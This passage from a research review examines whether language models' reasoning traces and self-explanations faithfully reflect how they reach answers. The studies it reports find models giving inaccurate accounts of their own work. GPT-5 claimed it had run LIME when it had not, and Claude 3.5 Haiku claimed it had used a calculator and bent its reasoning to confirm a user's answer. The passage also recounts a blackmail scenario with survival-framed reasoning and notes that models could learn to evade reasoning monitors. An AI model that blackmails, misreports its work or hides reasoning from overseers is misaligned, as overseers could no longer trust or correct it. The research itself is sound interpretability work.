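In the main example, a model working on a competition geometry problem writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This has no effect on the probability of its final answer. Later it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A, which leads it to find a wrong sign. The probability then rises from about 52% to about 94%, equivalent to 26 versus 47 out of 50 continuations reaching that answer. Both sentences look like routine self-checking, so a reader would have little reason to treat either one as the turning point.

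Du and colleagues then tested whether language models, acting as judges, could identify the important steps by reading the reasoning. They counted a step as important if they could be confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points, and only about 2% of steps qualified. The best judge without special training scored about one-ninth of the highest score that the noise in the estimates allowed. Training judges on examples helped much more with wrong answers than with right ones. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges rated most important, 55–60% were important when the final answer was wrong, but only 8–16% when it was right. Wrong answers may be easier partly because these models often introduced the error in the last step, which is an obvious place to look.

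The test used small models. The main results come from traces by Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, and no judge had more than 32 billion parameters. Judges without special training improved with size, so today's strongest models may do better, but trained judges hardly improved with size. All the traces were about mathematics, so the percentages may not carry over to medical reasoning.

Under this definition, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, a logically necessary step can have zero importance. Suppose a model always gets a long multiplication right if it can write out the working, but would fail if it had to answer immediately. The probability of the right answer is close to 100% before it writes anything, so no step can raise it much and every step has an importance of about zero. Du and colleagues also find that turning on reasoning mode increased the share of responses with a high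 probability of success at the first step from 24% to 61%. They conclude that those problems were effectively solved before the response began. This doesn't follow, because a high starting probability may only mean that the model can reliably solve the problem in writing.

Forced early answers and resampling can therefore give different results for the same trace. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) applied both methods to hard mathematics problems. With forced answers, calculations appeared to matter most, since each result changes the answer the model would give if stopped there. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more. Once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually do the calculations the plan requires. To reduce the problem of near-identical replacements, Bogdan and colleagues counted only continuations whose first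 sentence differed in meaning from the one it replaced.

When a sentence is resampled, the model may still bring back the same idea a few sentences later. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four rounds. Their absence had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, although a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Sentences that formed the plan had more influence. As Macar and colleagues point out, the experiment doesn't rule out a survival motive, since it could affect the choice without appearing in the text.

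### How an unmentioned cue affects the reasoning

Resampling can also show how a cue changes an answer without being mentioned in the trace. Zaman and Srivastava found that a trace written under a cue's influence makes the cued answer more likely even after the cue is removed. In an earlier experiment, Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a trace written with the cue present that ended in that answer and never mentioned the professor. They then gave the model the question without the cue, started its trace with the first sentence of the old one, and generated 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

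The model chose the professor's answer more often as they included more of the old trace. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a 2025 post about an earlier stage of this work, gives the example of a sentence favouring the cued answer that might have a 5% chance of appearing without the cue and a 10% chance with it. Such small changes can add up because a trace involves many choices about which fact to recall, how to put it and whether to reconsider. The cue also made the models less likely to reconsider, with the word "Wait" appearing 30% less often in the cued traces.

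A reader may therefore find no sentence where the model lied. In informal tests described in the post, other models read the nudged traces. Smaller models found nothing wrong with them, and even leading models of the time often accepted the flawed arguments, though they could easily answer the same questions on their own.

A strong cue can settle the answer almost at once rather than gradually. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B descriptions of personal conflicts in which most people had judged the writer to be in the wrong, with a cue suggesting the opposite. The model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time with the cue and 37% without it. Without the cue, 58% of responses contained at least one important step, but with it only 15% did, because the answer was nearly certain from the beginning. Du and colleagues kept the cue in the prompt when they resampled, whereas Macar and colleagues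 removed it, so the two experiments measure different things. Even when a cue settles the answer early, the text the model then writes can be biased enough to persuade a model that never saw the cue.

Nudges are easier to find in many traces than in one. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. Some remarks, such as that the candidate was overqualified, made a rejection more likely, and how often the model made them varied with the name. On average, differences in what the model wrote accounted statistically for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men, although the relationship was significant for only five of the eight résumés. A hospital could look for similar patterns in the traces for its male and female patients, even if no trace gave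 sex as a reason.

### A trace as working memory

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, propose thinking of a trace as a model's working memory. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write down what you needed in order to carry on, perhaps in abbreviations of your own, and leave out most of the thinking in between. A language model is in a similar position, since the text so far is the only thing that carries information from one token to the next. (Programs do store some intermediate results to save time, but the model could recompute them from the text.)

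Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems. To reach 42, it writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, using each number to calculate the later ones. The program needs these numbers to get the result, but they don't include the formula, and a different program could produce the same numbers. Another program might add 10 to every number it wrote and subtract 10 when reading them back. The altered numbers would work just as well, but they would mislead anyone who assumed they were the values used in the calculation.

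The first half of this argument is stronger than the second, since intermediate results needn't reveal how a model obtained them. A model that could use words in a private sense doesn't necessarily do so, and the rewording test suggests that it doesn't. If the 175-billion-parameter model had relied on a hidden code, another model's paraphrase should have lowered its accuracy, but accuracy barely changed. However, the test used a 2023 model with very short traces. Levy and colleagues also go too far in stating flatly that traces are not faithful explanations, because a working note can accurately record the step it was written for.

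The comparison does help explain why cues go unmentioned. A model doesn't need to write down that a professor favours C, because the professor's opinion is still in the prompt. But if it has to work something out from the cue, it may need to write out the steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation or a puzzle to decode. Among 21,272 responses in which the model couldn't have decoded the clue without writing, METR found only three whose traces plausibly neither showed the decoding nor mentioned the clue.

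METR's standard was looser than the one in most cue tests. A trace that showed the calculation would pass even if it attributed the numbers to a dream. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue, even when the clues were complex. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore. But a separate model that read the traces without seeing the clues detected their use 99.3% of the time, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. Such detection may matter more than an admission to someone who wants to catch a model taking a shortcut.

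Whether a model needs to write out its steps depends on the model as well as the task. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 more recent models and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply numbers of several digits without written steps, which most of the others couldn't. So a task that requires written steps from today's models may not require them from the next. Models often wrote out their steps even when they didn't need to. When they could have decoded a clue silently, they followed it without mentioning it in fewer than 30% of cases. Dhoot and Hao warn that this openness might disappear if developers trained models to avoid detection.

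A strong model probably doesn't need written steps to diagnose the bus driver. His symptoms fit a well-known pattern, and recognising it is more like answering the recall questions than doing a long calculation. The model may need to write very little to reach "dissection" or, with the triage note, "heart attack", so the reasoning it does write could be almost any plausible account.

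## Can a model explain an answer it has already given?

Unlike a reasoning trace, a reply to "why dissection?" comes too late to influence the diagnosis. When the model rereads the bus driver's case to write the reply, its activations may still contain the information that led to "dissection." But *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees the model will use that information to write the reply. It may instead start from the word "dissection" and give the reasons that usually support that diagnosis.

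*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that real introspection is unlikely because a model has no separate information about how it made its prediction. That doesn't quite follow, since the model could draw on its activations without keeping a separate record. But the paper is right that a single explanation is weak evidence, because the model may write a different one next time.

Some explanations are demonstrably false. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three models whether pairs of records described the same item, and how much each field had mattered. They then asked how the models had calculated those importance scores. GPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME, and gave the formulas. But LIME requires many answers to altered copies of the records, and GPT-5 hadn't produced any. In several replies it acknowledged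 that the scores were "illustrative placeholders" or came from a rule of thumb. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently described a rule of thumb and said that it hadn't run LIME. Its replies were more honest, but they don't show that it had used that rule. Llama 3.1 8B described different methods for different pairs.

A fluent admission of error is no more reliable. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to pick out a teenager's writing and explained their mistakes once they had the right answer. One model mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other, and its guesses were also the most governed by stereotypes. (The count is crude, since it only registers the word.)

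### What would have changed the answer?

A doctor can ask a model what would have changed its answer, rather than asking for its reasons. This kind of explanation is easier to test, because someone can make the change and see how the model responds. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, whom a model classifies as being at high risk of heart disease. If asked what would have changed the classification to low risk, the model might answer that a pressure of 110 would have.

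Suppose that the model in fact switches to "low risk" at 128. Its explanation is valid, because it really does answer "low risk" for the same man with a pressure of 110. (The researchers check this in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer can't influence the result.) But the explanation isn't minimal, meaning that it doesn't make the smallest change that works. It would lead the doctor to think that the man's pressure had to fall by 25 points, when 7 would have been enough. The difference is the excess distance:

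excess distance = distance to the proposed case − distance to the nearest case that changes the answer

Here it is 25 − 7 = 18 points. If the model had proposed 132, the change would have been small but invalid, because the model would still answer "high risk".

Finding the nearest case that changes a model's answer requires knowing the answers it would give to all the other cases. Mayne and colleagues therefore used three small artificial datasets, each containing every combination of a few details. The one for heart disease had 1,936 imaginary patients, described by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The others covered incomes and house prices. The researchers collected each model's answer to every case, then asked it to explain each answer by changing the case so that the answer would be different.

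When they weren't told to keep the change small, the seven models usually gave valid explanations that were far from minimal. The changes OpenAI's o3 proposed always altered its answer, but on average they were larger than necessary by 16% of the full range of the data for incomes, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, which works but reveals almost nothing about how the model values houses.

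The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work and explained how they would measure it. This time the models usually made changes that were too small. On the income questions, the average share of valid explanations fell from 97% to 36%. About 60% of o3's changes didn't work, though those that did overshot by only 1–2% of the range. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any dataset. Changing too little is worse than overshooting, because a doctor who is told that 132 would have meant low risk will believe something false.

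When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed changes failed under every wording, so unstable answers don't explain the failures. Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle either, since the reasoning models could almost always pick the closest of four cases. However, in 30 traces from a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the altered case. It often wrote as if some other model, which it couldn't consult, would make the decision. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised the share of valid changes only from 21% to 23%.

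Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting how it would answer in a separate conversation. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding such a reward. If a model predicts it would answer "low risk" at 128, the training program would give it that case and penalise a mismatch. A model could also avoid the penalty by answering so cautiously that it never contradicts itself, so Pres and colleagues recommend combining this reward with ordinary training for useful answers.

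Larger models may be better at this kind of explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) tested ten older open-weight models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then made small edits to the text to try to reverse their own answers. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

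Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship with general ability, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, so they may have missed most of the improvement. Their task was also harder in one respect, because a model editing a blood pressure reading has to find the value at which its answer changes, whereas replacing "terrible" with "great" may be enough to reverse its judgement of a film review. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, which doesn't show whether a smaller edit would have worked.

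Another prompt told the model to identify the key evidence for its answer before editing the text. The resulting edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as important, so readers would probably find them more convincing. But the edits reversed the model's answer less often, which means they were less faithful explanations.

### Do the reasons help predict other answers?

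A model may be able to describe roughly what influences its answer even if it can't identify where that answer would change. Researchers test this through simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's answers to related questions, with or without its explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations. It tested simulatability in 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

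The cases came from seven datasets. Three were medical (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer), and the others concerned incomes, employees leaving their jobs, a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each dataset. Except in the moral dilemmas, both cases in a pair were existing records, and they differed in at most two details. Using existing records avoided impossible patients, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

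For each pair, the procedure was as follows:

1. The model answers the original case and explains its answer.
2. A second language model, the predictor, sees the original case, the answer and the altered case. It predicts how the first model will answer the altered case.
3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the altered case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

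The researchers averaged the results over five predictors. An improvement from 95% to 98% accuracy leaves less room for error than one from 60% to 63%, so they divided the improvement by the largest one possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, or 30%. In 100 predictions, the explanations reduce the number of errors from 30 to 21. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

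Overall, every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. The subject mattered more than model size: the average gain was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all the Gemma models made predictions worse. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also reports positive results, from a test with both human and model predictors.

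To test whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how new she was, while Claude's focused on her low pay and her junior position for her age and education. When the case was changed so that she had been at the company longer and had a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both of these new answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

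Across all the cases, the difference was much smaller. A model's own explanations helped predictors more than the substitutes did in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. The substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, depending on the family, so most of what predictors learned was information another capable model could also have given them.

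Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to privileged self-knowledge. Some of it may come from the reasoning trace, which an outside model can't see, but the Gemma models, which don't write traces, had an advantage too. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5.2 generally treats a short time in a job as a strong sign that someone will leave, so it tends both to decide on that basis and to give it as a reason. Its explanation would then predict its answers better than Claude's explanation would, even if GPT-5.2 wrote it without access to how it had reached this decision. Experiments on activations can test more directly whether a model has such access.

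### Explanations that misled every predictor

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer, a serious failure that the averages don't show. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. That may overstate the problem, since their count includes cases in which the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation.

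A model's explanation of its choice can be misleading, as one moral dilemma shows. A self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that when a car can't brake, keeping to its course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that the four women were in the car and the four men were crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, again sparing the women. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal.

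The stated principle can't explain both choices, because swerving was equally active in each case. The versions differed only in who would die if the car swerved, and both choices killed the men. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have produced one of these reversals. But the researchers estimate that randomness in the models' answers accounts for only a minority of prediction errors.

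In the income questions, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age, but were 1.6 times as common when they differed in education. In the breast cancer questions, they were 1.83 times as common when only one patient had received radiotherapy. The models seem to have more trouble explaining how they use complicated evidence than mentioning a social bias. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained one income prediction for a never-married white woman by calling her occupation the dominant factor, and mentioned neither race nor marital status. It reversed the prediction when she was changed to a divorced black woman.

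### How both results can be true

The 2025 experiments required much more precise knowledge than the 2026 ones. A model can't name the smallest change that would switch its answer unless it knows that the switch happens at 128 rather than 127 or 130, but it may be able to help a predictor just by saying that high blood pressure counted against the patient. The 2026 cases described most measurements in broad categories such as "normal blood pressure", so exact thresholds seldom mattered. Similarly, a doctor might be right that the arm pressures decided her diagnosis, yet not know how small a difference would have changed her mind.

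The standard for success also differed. A proposed change succeeds only if it reverses the answer, whereas explanations show a positive gain if they raise the accuracy of predictions above the roughly 70% reached without them. Even with explanations, the predictors were wrong in about one case in five.

The 2026 study's result is less favourable to post-hoc explanations than it first appears, because the researchers varied whether the model wrote its answer or its explanation first, and the overall figures combine the two. An explanation written first can help to produce the answer, as *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* found for rationales, so it isn't an account of something already decided.

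Predictors also tended to expect too many changes. When the first model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation, and in 12% to 20% with one. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this reduction as correcting an error, but a confident list of reasons might make any answer look more stable, whether or not those were the real reasons. Stronger predictors wrongly predicted changes less often and gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy from the explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for weaker ones.

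### Is predicting behaviour enough?

Mayne and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related cases. In their earlier paper, Hong and Roth likewise describe this property, simulatability, as a special case of faithfulness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) instead presents it as a measure of usefulness, and warns that language models acting as predictors can bypass the explanations. The success of the substitute explanations supports this narrower view, because Claude's reasons can help someone predict GPT-5.2's answers but can't be a report of what happened inside GPT-5.2.

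The test also detects only influences that differ between the two cases. Suppose the exam question's opening sentence led the chatbot to its diagnosis of the bus driver, but the chatbot cited his back pain and arm pressures. If every altered case kept that sentence and the chatbot always answered "dissection", a predictor using the explanation would correctly predict that answer whenever the symptoms stayed severe, so the false explanation would score well.

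A faithful explanation can also score badly. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that the two outcomes were equivalent and that it was choosing one arbitrarily. If that was true, no explanation could have helped a predictor guess which option it would choose next time. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine whether such a statement is faithful. Finding out would require asking the same question many times and seeing whether the choices varied.

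So predictive success is good evidence that an explanation contains some information about how a model behaves, but it doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. That information may be what a doctor needs if she wants to know how the chatbot will treat her next patient, but it isn't enough for a hospital investigating what caused a particular wrong diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues also caution that an average gain may not give enough assurance where a single failure could be dangerous.

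### Importance scores computed from outside

A hospital can use outside software such as LIME to explain the model's answer, instead of relying on the model's own account. Teofili and colleagues compared such methods with models' own explanations on ten datasets of paired records, such as product listings from two shops.

Researchers tested importance scores by first removing the parts of the records scored as most important and measuring how quickly the model's accuracy fell. They calculated the area under the accuracy curve, where a smaller area means better scores. Self-explanations had average areas of 0.15 to 0.32 when they scored whole fields, such as a product's name, while the outside methods stayed below 0.1. Other explanations propose a change to the records that is meant to reverse the answer. The models' own proposals did so in 63% to 81% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for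 the outside methods.

The comparison somewhat favours the outside methods. CERTA, which achieved the 100%, tests changes on the model until the answer reverses, so it has already checked any change it reports. The model has to propose a change without testing it. The test for importance scores also resembles the way the outside methods calculate them, since both alter parts of the record. But this advantage doesn't matter to a user who wants an accurate score.

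In a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two approaches by how much they helped a predictor. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The predictor, GPT-5 mini, then predicted how each model would answer another question about the same passage. The outside method found the sentence or word that most affected the original answer when altered, and a template turned this into a plain statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows the change in the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

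| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's explanation, written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential sentence, found from outside | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential word, found from outside | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Model's reasoning, written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The outside method helped much more than the models' post-hoc explanations when it identified a whole sentence, but it hardly helped when it identified a single word. A word may be influential, but a reader can't do much with it out of context. Rewriting the method's findings in more fluent prose reduced the benefit to about 2 points.

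The large gains from prior reasoning are harder to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning already discusses the subject of the new question, so the predictor may have found the answer there. Reasoning from one model also helped to predict the others, which suggests that much of the benefit came from information about the passage. Mayne and colleagues tested very different cases and found the opposite ranking for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations to the user helped predictors more than their reasoning traces did. The traces were more than five times as long, and only the explanations had to list the factors that mattered.

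Self-explanations take much less computation than outside methods. A model can write one in the same response as its answer, while an outside method needs a new answer for every altered copy of the case, and a long case has many words to alter. Teofili and colleagues therefore combined the two in a method called ELLMER. It prompts the model for importance scores in three different wordings, keeps the parts of the record that come up most often, and has the outside software test mainly those. ELLMER used between one-tenth and one-hundredth as many tokens as the outside methods alone and was nearly as accurate. In the bus driver's case, the software would start with the back pain and the arm pressures, because the chatbot gave those as its reasons. If the triage note had determined the answer and the chatbot hadn't mentioned it, a search limited to those reasons could miss the note's influence.

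## What do a model's internal computations show about its explanations?

If the triage note led the chatbot to answer "heart attack" but the chatbot doesn't mention the note when asked why, it may just have been justifying the answer it had already given. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that the note may instead have shaped the reasons without appearing in them, for example by making the model emphasize findings that fit a heart attack. The doctor couldn't tell which had happened even by reading hundreds of replies. A researcher would have to alter the model's activations and see whether the explanation changes.

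The paper demonstrates the problem by testing small models on 2,116 multiple-choice questions. The cue was a claim that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, it raised the share of answers picking that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had picked it, two of the three models mentioned the expert in fewer than 2% of their explanations, and the third in 6.4%.

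These figures don't show whether the expert's opinion affected the other explanations. To find out, the paper asks for a comparison between two changes to the activations. One alters the information about which option the expert chose. The other is a control that resembles it as closely as possible but carries none of that information. Only the difference counts as evidence:

specificity = effect of altering the cue information − effect of the matched control

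The control is necessary because almost any disturbance of a model's activations will change its output a little. Researchers must also report how large each change was and set their rules before they see the final data. If the test fails, the link is "not established" rather than disproved, since the model might use the information through a route nobody tested.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

An explanation is easier to check when researchers can work out how the model reached its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, managed this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. The model worked along two routes at once:

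- The approximate route deals in rough sizes. One part of the model responds to adding something near 57. This feeds a part that responds to adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn favours totals near 92.
- The exact route deals in last digits. The model has in effect memorised a table of one-digit sums, and the entry for 6 and 9 favours totals that end in 5.

Together the routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

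When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same two routes, so the model hadn't switched to the schoolbook method.

The explanation is partly right, because the model did combine a 6 and a 9 to get the final 5. But the researchers found no step that carried a 1, and the 9 in 95 came from the rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do sums through a separate process, so nothing required the two to match. The explanation is still a good justification, since anyone can use it to check that 95 is right.

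### What an attribution graph shows

The researchers found the two routes by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between a prompt and the next token. The numbers inside a model are hard to interpret because each is involved in many unrelated tasks. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes how the researchers trained a replacement model to imitate parts of the original using features, which are units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For a given prompt, software calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. In the graph, the features are points and the contributions are arrows between them. Researchers then discard the weak arrows, label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones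 by hand.

Because the graph describes the replacement, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by changing the corresponding activations in the original. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also tested the table of sums this way, on a list of references. To predict a year of publication, the model had to add the journal's volume number, 36, to 1959. When they replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

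One of the diagnosis graphs concerns a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen. When asked for the one other symptom to check, the model chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph supports this explanation. Features for her pregnancy and blood pressure contributed most to the features for pre-eclampsia, a word that wasn't in the prompt, and those made the answer "visual disturbances" more likely. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely reply became a question about decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease, another diagnosis whose features were active in the graph.

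Another graph was less conclusive. The prompt described a 45-year-old man who had become tired and breathless, with swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, and explained that chest pain would raise suspicion of an acute heart condition. But the features for that condition received only weak input from his symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses, as its explanation implied.

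They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Where the replacement fails to match the original, the graph contains "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The original method also didn't explain the model's attention, the process that moves information from one word to another, so a graph couldn't show why the model drew on a particular word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added a way to trace this. Even with this addition, a graph may not explain how a chatbot reached a particular diagnosis.

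### Three traces compared with the computation

Lindsey and colleagues also compared graphs with the reasoning that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote before answering mathematics problems. In one problem the model needed the square root of 0.64. Its trace worked from the square root of 64, and the graph showed the same calculation.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't readily compute. The model falsely wrote that it had used a calculator, which it had no access to, and gave a number. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation. This evidence is weaker than in the other two cases, because the method may have missed a calculation.

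The researchers then gave the model the cosine problem again, with a note from the user saying he had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. According to the graph, the model divided the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and presented this as the cosine. To a reader, the calculation would appear to confirm the user's answer. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division moved the model away from 0.8.

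The researchers checked their interpretation by changing the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the user's number. In the square-root problem, it always ended at the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This is strong evidence that the user's answer drove the reasoning in the cosine problem, and anyone could run the check without access to the model's internals. The graph shows how the answer did so in a particular trace, but not why the model used the suggestion at all. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find, and searching for an unknown influence on a diagnosis would be much harder.

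### Can a model detect a change in its own activations?

The addition example shows a model describing its own computation wrongly, but a model might be able to report other internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for calling such a report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output, and it must internally register something about the state before reporting it. A report could fail the last condition if researchers pushed a model towards the word "love" and asked what it was thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because the push had made that word the most likely.

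Lindsey's main experiment plants a known concept in the activations:

1. Record the activations as the model prepares to answer "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average for many other words. What remains is a pattern that represents dust.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the dust pattern to the activations while the model responds.
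4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, says yes before mentioning dust, and identifies the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer (one of the successive stages in which a model processes text). With nothing injected, none of the commercial Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. Random patterns had to be much stronger before the model reported anything, and it then did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

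Failures were often obvious. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. Successful replies also contained details he couldn't verify, such as descriptions of how the thought felt, and he warns that the model may have invented them. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

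Another of his experiments is closer to an ordinary request for an explanation. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also added the pattern for bread to the model's activations before that point, it accepted the word as intentional. Its account of an earlier output therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text. The claim that the word was intentional was still false, since the model hadn't chosen it.

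*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open-weight models, using 821 concepts. The percentages for injected thoughts exclude incoherent replies.

| Result | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a thought, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Names the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
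| Detects a thought when there is none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Their controls also show that an injection can easily produce false claims. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so such false claims don't account for the whole effect. At many other layers, however, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

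*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Lindsey co-wrote, again found no false positives, and found that detection was strongest in models trained to act as assistants. It also cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which further training greatly raised the rates, with models detecting up to 95.5% of injections and naming 71.2% of concepts they hadn't seen in training. But such training may give a model a special mechanism for this task instead of revealing a general ability.

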